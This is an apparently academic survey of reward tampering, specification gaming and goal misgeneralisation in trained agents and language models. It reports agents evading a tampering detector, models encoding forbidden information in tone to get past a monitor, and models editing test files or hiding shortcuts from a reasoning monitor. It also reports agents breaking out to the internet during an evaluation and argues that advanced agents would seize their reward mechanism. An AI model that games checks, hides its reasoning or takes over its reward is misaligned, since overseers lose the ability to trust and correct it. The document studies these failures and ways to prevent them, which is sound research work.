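Even when all three conditions hold, an agent can still influence the overseer in some ways. For example, it might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant user need not shut it down. Obedience is easier to specify because it does not depend on the user's values, but it still requires a definition of shutdown, which is simple for a machine with a plug and much harder for a system that has delegated its work to other agents.

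## Do trained agents do what the incentive analysis predicts?

In small test environments, trained agents mostly do what the incentive analysis predicts. Agents that could get more reward by tampering usually learned to tamper, and most of the tampering stopped when researchers changed the training objective so that it no longer rewarded tampering. Large language models are less predictable. Given the same coding tasks and chance to cheat, some models never cheat and others cheat almost every time.

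### Objectives that make tampering pointless

Everitt and colleagues describe several agent designs that remove paths from the agent's actions through the reward process to its reward. They also work out what an optimal agent of each design would do in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. In that grid, the reward parameters initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds. A user corrects them if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change them itself. The predictions for each design come from the diagrams rather than from training, and they apply only to optimal agents.

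A standard agent scores each future state with the reward function in place at that time, so it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). In *current-RF optimisation* (RF stands for "reward function"), the agent at time k scores every future state with the function it has now, so it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code. This change removes the arrow from later parameters to the reward. Setting both parameters to +1 no longer raises the agent's score, because the agent would judge the result by its present parameters, which count a delivered diamond as −1.

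The later parameters still guide the agent's later actions, though. An agent that plans for this avoids the user and delivers the rocks, as described earlier.

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that such an agent's only incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might change it to learn from the user's reaction. It must also score only the state of the world, not which reward function is in place.

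Another version of current-RF optimisation ignores future changes to the reward function. The agent plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions, although those actions will really follow whatever function is then in place. The plan contains no link from later parameters to later actions, so the agent has no reason to influence the parameters. This version does not need the assumption about information. In the grid, the agent passes the user, accepts the correction and delivers the diamond, without changing the parameters itself.

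That result depends partly on the layout, because the user stands next to the agent's starting point, on the way to the objects. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would deliver the rocks.

The learning algorithm may determine which version a designer gets. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the agent will make the best choice afterwards, whereas a related algorithm, SARSA, uses the choice the agent actually makes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA take them into account.

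In *direct learning*, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. The objective no longer includes the implemented reward function, and the agent cannot change the intended parameters, Θ*. This design requires assumptions like those above, but about the user's feedback. In the grid, the agent visits the user and then delivers the diamond.

The weak point is the agent's model of how feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relationship from experience, and the designer has to specify it. One proposal is to assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this assumption does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted.

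A *counterfactual reward function* is the reward function the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent's real actions cannot affect it. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it delivers the diamond.

Learning from the corrections the user would have given if the agent had stayed put avoids having to specify a model of the feedback, but the user's corrections must work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction. For example, if its pushing scratches the floor and the user tells it to stop, it might carry on, because the user would never have said that if the agent had stayed put.

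| Objective | Link it removes | Predicted behaviour of an optimal agent | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | sets both parameters to +1 and delivers everything | −1 |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | later parameters → reward | avoids the user and delivers the rocks | −2 |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | later parameters → reward and planned actions | passes the user and delivers the diamond | 1 |
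| Direct learning | implemented parameters → reward | visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual function | actions → parameters used for the reward | predicts the correction and delivers the diamond | 1 |

None of these designs stops an agent from feeding its reward function false information, such as by taping pictures of diamonds to the camera lens. *Belief-based rewards* address this by removing the direct arrow from the camera's view to the reward and giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead. The view still affects those beliefs, but an agent that knows it has taped a picture to the lens need not believe it is looking at a diamond.

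The agent could still gain by changing the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose one model encodes "90% likely to be in state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), while another lists the states in the opposite order and encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in place has no reason to influence later models.

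Everitt and colleagues show only that a suitable belief-based reward function exists for the grid with fake diamonds. The agent's view is accurate at first, and trying to add a fifth fake object clears the lens, so keeping track of where the real diamond is helps the agent make good predictions. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and one that does may be hard to find.

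In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise several of these designs. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the program that computes the reward. The agent maximises the effect of its actions on its reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part.

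To calculate this, we give the delicate variables the values they would have had under some default behaviour, and let everything else depend on the action the agent is considering. We get a form of current-RF optimisation if the default is to keep the reward parameters as they are, and a counterfactual reward function if the default is a safe policy. In the grid, the current-RF agent delivers the diamond if it happens to pass the user, and the counterfactual agent delivers it whether or not it does.

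Beyond a single step, experiments alone are not in general enough to determine the effect the agent is supposed to maximise, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. The delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that an agent not trying to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident.

### Tampering in a simulated world

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in REALab, a 3D simulation that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open the door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode.

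Their remedy has two parts. First, the agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent maximises approval for its current action only, so it has no reason to set up opportunities to tamper later.

Second, they decouple the feedback from what the agent does. Suppose working deserves an approval of 1, and pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and receives the supervisor's feedback on the other. If it carries out the button press, the feedback is 11 for working and 10 for pressing. If it carries out the work, the feedback is 1 for working and 0 for pressing. Working gets 1 point more than pressing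 in both cases, so the agent learns to work.

The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried approval with both Q-learning and policy gradients, which adjust the agent's policy directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
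| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with feedback it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients brought tampering down to the same level, but most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. Agents trained that way tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

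The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector went off in 98% of episodes with a previously unseen standard agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. This agent still had an incentive to tamper, and now also had an incentive to hide the tampering.

The objective did not fully determine what the agents learned. When Uesato and colleagues left out a correction for how often the Q-learning agent asked about each action, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, even though the feedback was the same. They conclude that looking at an algorithm's reward may not be enough to find out what it optimises. A utility node copied from the training objective may therefore be wrong even in a simple case.

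Decoupled approval also has drawbacks. The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, and the agents needed about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

The theory also assumes that tampering changes the answers to all questions equally. Suppose instead that the button adds 10 only to feedback about pressing the button. If the agent presses it with probability p, feedback about pressing averages 10p, while feedback about working averages 1. Training then favours pressing once p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if the agent rarely takes such actions.

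REALab may also understate the problem. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that REALab's blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in real tasks, which makes tampering less likely.

### Short-sighted training for language models

MONA, a training method developed by Farquhar and colleagues, also relies on short-sighted optimisation and approval. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same feedback so that only the planning horizon differed.

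In one setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash processes loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then decides from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

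With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such drop, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

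The second setting was a coding task in which the model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests that were valid but too easy, and programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA got less reward in training, but its programs did better on the separate tests. The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera with one box and then get credit for pushing two boxes into a hole instead of one. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

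MONA removed the behaviour in all three settings. Its main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a long-term strategy whose value the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which top players at first thought was a blunder. MONA also does not stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

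A trained agent can be far from optimal, as a mistake in the loan experiment shows. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. An optimal agent would have mentioned it, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left it out and encoded it in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it rarely received the reward for doing so.

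### Harm that remains without an incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives in a simple world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river.

A standard agent pushes the person and gets a reward of 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce this to −1, but the designer may not have thought to include one. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it doesn't use the person as a means and takes the long path for a reward of 1. However, it gives no weight to the person's welfare, and it takes the short path if they fall into the river for some other reason.

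The second experiment used simulated recommender systems that earned a point for each click. Users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown. The researchers regularly copied the systems with the highest scores and discarded those with the lowest, which favoured systems that made users more predictable. To remove this incentive, they calculated the scores as if users' preferences had developed independently of the recommendations.

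All three methods tested for calculating those preferences slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But users' preferences in this simulation were not stable. Even random recommendations changed them to some extent, so removing the incentive to influence them did not fully prevent them from changing.

### Language models with a chance to cheat

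In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases. More recent models cheat far more often in some tests, although most of these tests offer easier ways to cheat.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one specification called for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The models were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model cheated if it edited the test file, which is tampering, or wrote a program that passed the contradictory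 test, which is closer to gaming.

In 600 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 86% of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%. These three models noted the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly reported it in only 27%. GPT-5.6 had never chosen a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked it about similar dilemmas in conversation.

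The causal influence diagram is the same for every model, with a path from the model's decision through the test results to acceptance. The path shows how a model could benefit from cheating, but not whether a particular model will cheat. The experiment did not train the models or reward them for being accepted, so a utility node for acceptance is only a guess about what they were pursuing.

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. They tried this with the original five models and two others, which had cheated 69% and 100% of the time without it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Cheating would still have made all the tests pass, so the sentence did not remove the path. It probably changed how the models understood the task. The original instructions conflicted, so the cheating rates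 partly measure how each model resolved the conflict.

Other experiments show that training history also affects whether a model cheats. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of artificial tasks in which cheating required a model to cause serious harm and evade oversight. Without any special training, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each cheated successfully on more than half of these tasks. Training models to cheat in ways that did only minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating on these tasks from 28% to 78%, although the tasks offered the same opportunities as before.

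Such behaviour has also occurred outside artificial tasks. Ozer and Nti recount a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet. The agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for ways to improve their scores.

An incentive diagram would need to be combined with some measure of what training reinforces. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

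### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. They found that this can detect cheating far more effectively than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs. A developer might then be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

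Ward and colleagues predicted in 2023 that this kind of feedback could backfire. They considered a person who rewards a model according to an interpretation of its internal computations. The diagram has a path from the internals through the interpretation to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the interpretation. They concluded that the model would have an incentive to fool the interpreter by obfuscating its thoughts.

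The argument treats the model's internals as its decision. Ward and colleagues justify this by asking what would change if the model had been trained with different feedback. The network's internal activity would change, but the way that activity produces behaviour would not, so they place the decision in the internals. The argument applies even more easily to written reasoning, because the model chooses the words.

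In October 2026, Google published results from a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's safety work on its new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

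If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled from 11.2 to 45.9 (1.26 × 36.4), while mentioned ones fell only from 88.8 to 80.1. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

A simple example shows why an optimal agent would hide its shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point, and the agent loses 0.5 points if it mentions the shortcut. Working honestly earns nothing extra, an open shortcut earns 0.5 and a silent one earns 1. If the agent took the silent shortcut but the mention were added anyway, its reward would fall from 1 to 0.5, so it has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the mention. Raising the penalty would deter open shortcuts but would not change the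 reward for silent ones.

An optimal agent would therefore take every shortcut silently if it could do so without writing about them. Google's model moved in that direction, as Ward and colleagues' argument suggests, but it still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run. The incentive analysis correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

### When another variable takes over

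Removing the incentive to control a variable achieves little if the agent's best policy still changes that variable. Suppose provocative posts make users angry, and anger changes both their opinions and the pages they visit. A recommender earns 2 points for each user whose opinion changes. To protect users' opinions, the designer gives the 2 points for visits to those pages instead. Opinions no longer have a path to the reward, so there is no ICI on them. But the best policy is still to provoke every user, so their opinions change just as much as before.

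Farquhar, Carey and Everitt credit Armstrong and Gorman with the general point that an agent may systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to control if that variable and the agent's utility carry information about each other.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed how MONA calculated approval in the loan task. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of a model and scored the resulting loan decision, instead of asking an overseer whether the application looked good. The agent in training could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later decisions, but it could gain by influencing the frozen model's decisions. It soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the text, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that approval depend on whether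 a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid can have the same weakness. In the earlier example where tape marks the goal area, an agent that gains nothing by changing its reward parameters can still move the tape. To rule this out, the designer also has to treat the tape, and anything else that could take its place, as part of the reward function.

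## Why does goal misgeneralisation escape the incentive criteria?

In goal misgeneralisation, a system that did well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The incentive criteria can't define this failure because they start from the utility in the diagram. During training, the intended goal and a wrong one can earn the same utility, and the diagram doesn't determine which one the system will learn.

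### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning. It occurs when an agent in an environment unlike the one it trained in still acts capably but gets little reward, apparently because it is optimising something other than the training reward.

To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. The path may come from an agent with some goal, or from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions and need not serve any goal. Each explanation averages over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible they seem in advance. The policy misgeneralises if its reward is low and, on average,

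p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The researchers tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. Some routes went straight to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved. The calculated probability that an agent had produced the route was 0.9999 for these, and about 0.07 for routes that mostly wandered at random. The test can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, at least here. But the researchers generated the routes with simple rules instead of training agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

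Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation covers any learning system. They call a system *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it performs well at that goal without tuning. A system misgeneralises if, in a new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. It need not represent that goal internally or want to pursue it.

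The capability condition changes how some cases are classified. Suppose an agent in a video game is meant to collect a coin, but the coin is on a ledge that it never learned to climb, so it runs to the end of the level instead. It runs there efficiently and gets no reward, so its behaviour meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, unless a little more training would teach the agent to climb.

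Both definitions apply to a trained policy and refer to a goal other than the training reward. A standard causal influence diagram (CID) contains neither the trained policy nor that goal.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

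The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and more variation helped further. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin had some influence on them.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so "go right" is the better description. The agent also has a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the trained policy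 was maximising neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

In a maze game, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they went to the corner anyway. Other agents, trained with the cheese at a random place within a region around the corner, also used location as a shortcut unless the region was quite large.

It is sometimes unclear which generalisation is wrong. Another maze agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is misgeneralisation if the designer wanted lines but not if the designer wanted yellow things, and the training reward fits both goals.

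A third game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

Similar mistakes occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to request their values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but for 6 + 2, which has none, it generated the question "What's 6?"

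More recent evidence from language models is harder to classify. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, models trained to cheat in mildly harmful ways also cheated more often when the harm was serious. The training examples fitted both "cheat when it does little harm" and "cheat whenever you can", much as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals. But the researchers were teaching the models to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show a correct objective leading to a wrong goal.

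Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to drives and heuristics that did well in training, rather than to coherent misaligned goals. The author suspects the main cause is poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check. If so, a flawed objective and an unintended generalisation from it may both contribute to the same behaviour, and there may be no single wrong goal behind it.

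### A model of the coin

A small model of CoinRun shows how the incentive criteria apply to it. The coin's position, C, is left or right. The agent sees C and makes a decision, D, to go left or right. The utility, U, is 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. Going right also takes the agent to a wall, W. The diagram has an information link from C to D, an arrow from D to W, and arrows from C and D to U, but no arrow from W to U.

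Consider two policies. *Follow the coin* goes wherever the coin is, and *go right* ignores the coin. The table gives their average utility.

| Position of the coin | Follow the coin | Go right | Response incentive on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (training) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Left 2% of the time (more varied training) | 1 | 0.98 | yes |
| Left half the time (deployment) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

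When the coin is always on the right, going to the coin and going right are both optimal policies. The second policy ignores the coin, so there is no response incentive (RI) on the coin.

The wall can't have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it in any of the three cases, because it has no path to the utility. Yet an agent that always goes right reaches the wall every time, and someone watching it at deployment might reasonably conclude that it was looking for the wall. An impact incentive on the wall is possible, since every optimal policy reaches the wall in training, but the same holds if the agent has learned to follow the coin.

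In training, collecting keys helped the agent to open chests, so the diagram for that game has a path from the agent's decisions through the keys to the reward, and admits an ICI on the keys. A designer could list every variable with an ICI in training as something the agent might come to pursue for its own sake. That list would be useful, but it would not include the wall, which had no ICI in training.

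If the coin is on the left in 2% of training cases, *go right* averages 0.98 and only *follow the coin* is optimal, so there is an RI on the coin. There would also be one if the coin were on the left once in a million cases, because an RI is either present or absent. The coin's value of information, which is how much the agent would lose by not seeing the coin, does depend on how often the coin is on the left. It is 0, 0.02 and 0.5 in the three rows of the table.

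The size of this loss matters for what an agent learns. Let r be the probability that the agent goes right when the coin is on the right, and l the probability that it goes right when the coin is on the left. In the second row, its average utility is

0.98 × r + 0.02 × (1 − l).

Raising r by 0.1 adds 0.098 to the average, while lowering l by 0.1 adds 0.002. The training signal is therefore 49 times stronger for the agent's reaction to a coin on the right than for its reaction to a coin on the left. When the coin is always on the right, the average is r, and training provides no signal about l. The agent's reaction to a coin on the left then depends on its network's inductive biases, which are tendencies in how it extends what it has learned about coins on the right.

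In CoinRun, a weak incentive over a long training run seems to have been enough to make the agent respond. But a response incentive in training does not guarantee that a trained agent will respond. When the cheese's place in the maze varied, the best policy depended on where it was, yet agents still used the corner as a guide.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case. In a grid world, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields for protection, and when a monster hits a shield, both are destroyed. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training it had earned reward for apples and never for shields, so it had the information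 it needed to learn the right goal. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

### Why no criterion of this kind can work

The same difficulty affects any criterion that, like ICIs and RIs, uses only the training and deployment models, including all their probabilities, and the utility they share. In the coin model, these inputs are the same whether training produces an agent that follows the coin or one that always goes right, so the criterion must classify both agents in the same way. But only the agent that always goes right misgeneralises, so the criterion is wrong about one of them.

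Comparing the two models can still be useful. The coin has a response incentive at deployment but not in training, so the designer can see that deployment will require a response that training never tested. This warning is about the training set-up, and it applies equally to an agent that has learned to follow the coin. The comparison can also miss the problem. If the coin is on the left in 2% of training cases, it has a response incentive in both models, but an agent may still have learned to ignore it.

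Requiring an optimal policy to make the best decision in every situation, including those with a probability of zero, would exclude *go right* but make the forecast worse. When the coin is on the left, the best decision is to go left, even if this situation never arises in training. Only *follow the coin* would then be optimal, and there would be an RI on the coin even in training. But agents get no feedback on situations that never occur, and the CoinRun agents mostly failed to follow the coin as this stricter assumption predicts they would.

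Another option is to give the criterion the trained policy as an extra input. It could then detect that *go right* averages 0.5 at deployment when 1 was possible. But a low score isn't enough to show goal misgeneralisation, because a misgeneralising agent also has to be competent. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is, and a policy called *freeze* goes right when the coin is on the right and stays put when the coin is on the left. *Freeze* earns the same utility as *go right* wherever the coin is, so it also averages 1 in training and 0.5 at deployment. Yet *freeze* looks like a failure of capability, while *go right* gets efficiently to the end of every level. The utility in the diagram can't distinguish the two policies, so we have to consider what else each might be achieving.

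Every policy is optimal for *some* other utility, so checking whether such a utility exists would not help identify misgeneralisation. For example, *Freeze* is optimal for a utility that gives a point for going right when the coin is there and a point for staying put when it isn't. Researchers avoid this problem by limiting which goals count. Langosco and colleagues considered only goals of reaching a particular square in their grid experiment. Shah and colleagues require each of their examples to have a non-trivial task on which the system does almost as well as possible. A definition of misgeneralisation therefore needs both the training utility and a set of candidate goals, or some other account of what the system has learned.

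### Is gaming any different?

A defender of the incentive criteria could argue that the criteria don't define specification gaming or reward tampering by themselves either. Gaming and tampering are also behaviours, and the combined definitions given earlier also require a policy and some information from the designer. On this view, misgeneralisation just requires one more input.

But the incentive still helps define gaming, because a policy games the score by doing something that raises it. Once the designer has supplied the intended utility and a base policy, the ICI comparison can identify the variable through which the agent gains. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat gains through the targets it hits.

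Nothing in the coin model corresponds to those targets. Suppose the coin is on the left and the agent goes right. Giving the wall the value it would have had if the agent had gone left leaves the utility at 0, so the comparison shows no gain through the wall. A gaming policy must also be optimal for the score, and going right is not optimal at deployment. It is optimal in training, but there the designer gets everything they wanted.

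Supplying the intended utility doesn't help, because it is the same as the training utility in this model. Defining gaming requires information about what the designer wants, but defining misgeneralisation requires information about what the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues similarly distinguish systems that exploit a badly specified reward, and so score highly on it, from misgeneralising systems, which score poorly on the reward they were meant to pursue.

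The objection has more force for prediction. We cannot tell from a path in the diagram whether a trained agent will game its score, as the varied behaviour of language models on the coding tasks showed. Nor can we always tell why it does. A model may edit a test file to get a higher score, or out of a habit that happened to be rewarded in training. Both count as gaming while the edits raise the score, and we can tell them apart only when the edits no longer do.

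### Do trained agents pursue reward?

In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that a trained system maximises the utility in the diagram. They define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal. They consider only "outer alignment", which concerns the training process and its objective, and not "inner alignment", which concerns what the learned system itself optimises. An agent that has learned some other goal might therefore tamper for reasons that their diagrams do not include.

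Everitt and colleagues also model agents that continue to learn while in use, whereas the CoinRun agents had stopped learning when they were tested. An agent that kept learning would find that going right earns nothing when the coin is on the left, but it might find out too late. In another grid world by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it had become skilled, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent could never recover.

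Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would indeed pursue reward. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If we send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied us, and no observation can refute this. It therefore has an incentive to intervene in how it receives its reward.

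In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's goal might be to raise the number on the box, or only the number that the camera reads. The two numbers match throughout normal training, but if the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, its reward rises to 1 whatever the box displays.

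Like the coin and the wall, the box and the camera reading match during training but later differ. But Cohen's ideal agent considers and tests both possibilities rather than settling on one by accident. In the interview, Cohen discusses a case much like CoinRun, with a star that is always on the right in training. When the star moves, Cohen says, a rational agent should try whichever goal seems more plausible and change its behaviour immediately if it gets no reward. Cohen regards certainty about either goal as a failure of hypothesis testing, and expects this failure to limit how advanced such agents can become.

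The agents in the experiments were far from this ideal. The agent that followed the anti-expert, for example, kept doing so despite seeing its negative rewards. This shows that an agent can be skilled without treating reward as evidence about its goal. It does not refute Cohen, whose claim is about much more capable agents.

The interviewers also object that reward may not be what trained agents aim at. In the reinforcement learning methods behind CoinRun, reward makes the actions that led to it more likely during training. The agents earned reward after running right, so training strengthened that behaviour. This process does not require the agent to have any concept of reward. Training favours policies that earn a lot of reward, but it equally favours policies that pursue anything that always came with the reward, such as reaching the end of the level. An agent that later discovers where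 its reward is stored may have no motive to alter it, because training never strengthened one.

This objection is stronger for game-playing agents than for language models. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they could reason about how to get it, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning. That makes reward-seeking possible, but other motives would also lead to high reward.

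Human evolution suggests that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selects for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food and love than about maximising their descendants. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can only select on what happens in real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such novelties in advance and train the agent to handle them.

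Imagining new situations would help if the algorithm already knew how to score them. A CoinRun agent could imagine a level with the coin on the left, but it would also have to predict whether the coin or the end of the level earns the reward there, and its experience fits both answers. If the designers let the algorithm use the game's actual reward function, the imagined levels would work like extra training levels.

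### When tampering counts as misgeneralisation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. People want an AI system to learn the goals they set, but it learns instead that it could get more reward by taking control of the reward mechanism. The paper compares this to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it is fully grown and realises that it can take the fish.

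They also argue that tampering is the only correct way for a reward-maximising agent to generalise. Every time the agent succeeded in training, a high value appeared in a particular place in computer memory. An agent that understands this can conclude that, whatever the task, it only needs to write a high value there. It can reach this conclusion even if it never had a chance to tamper during training.

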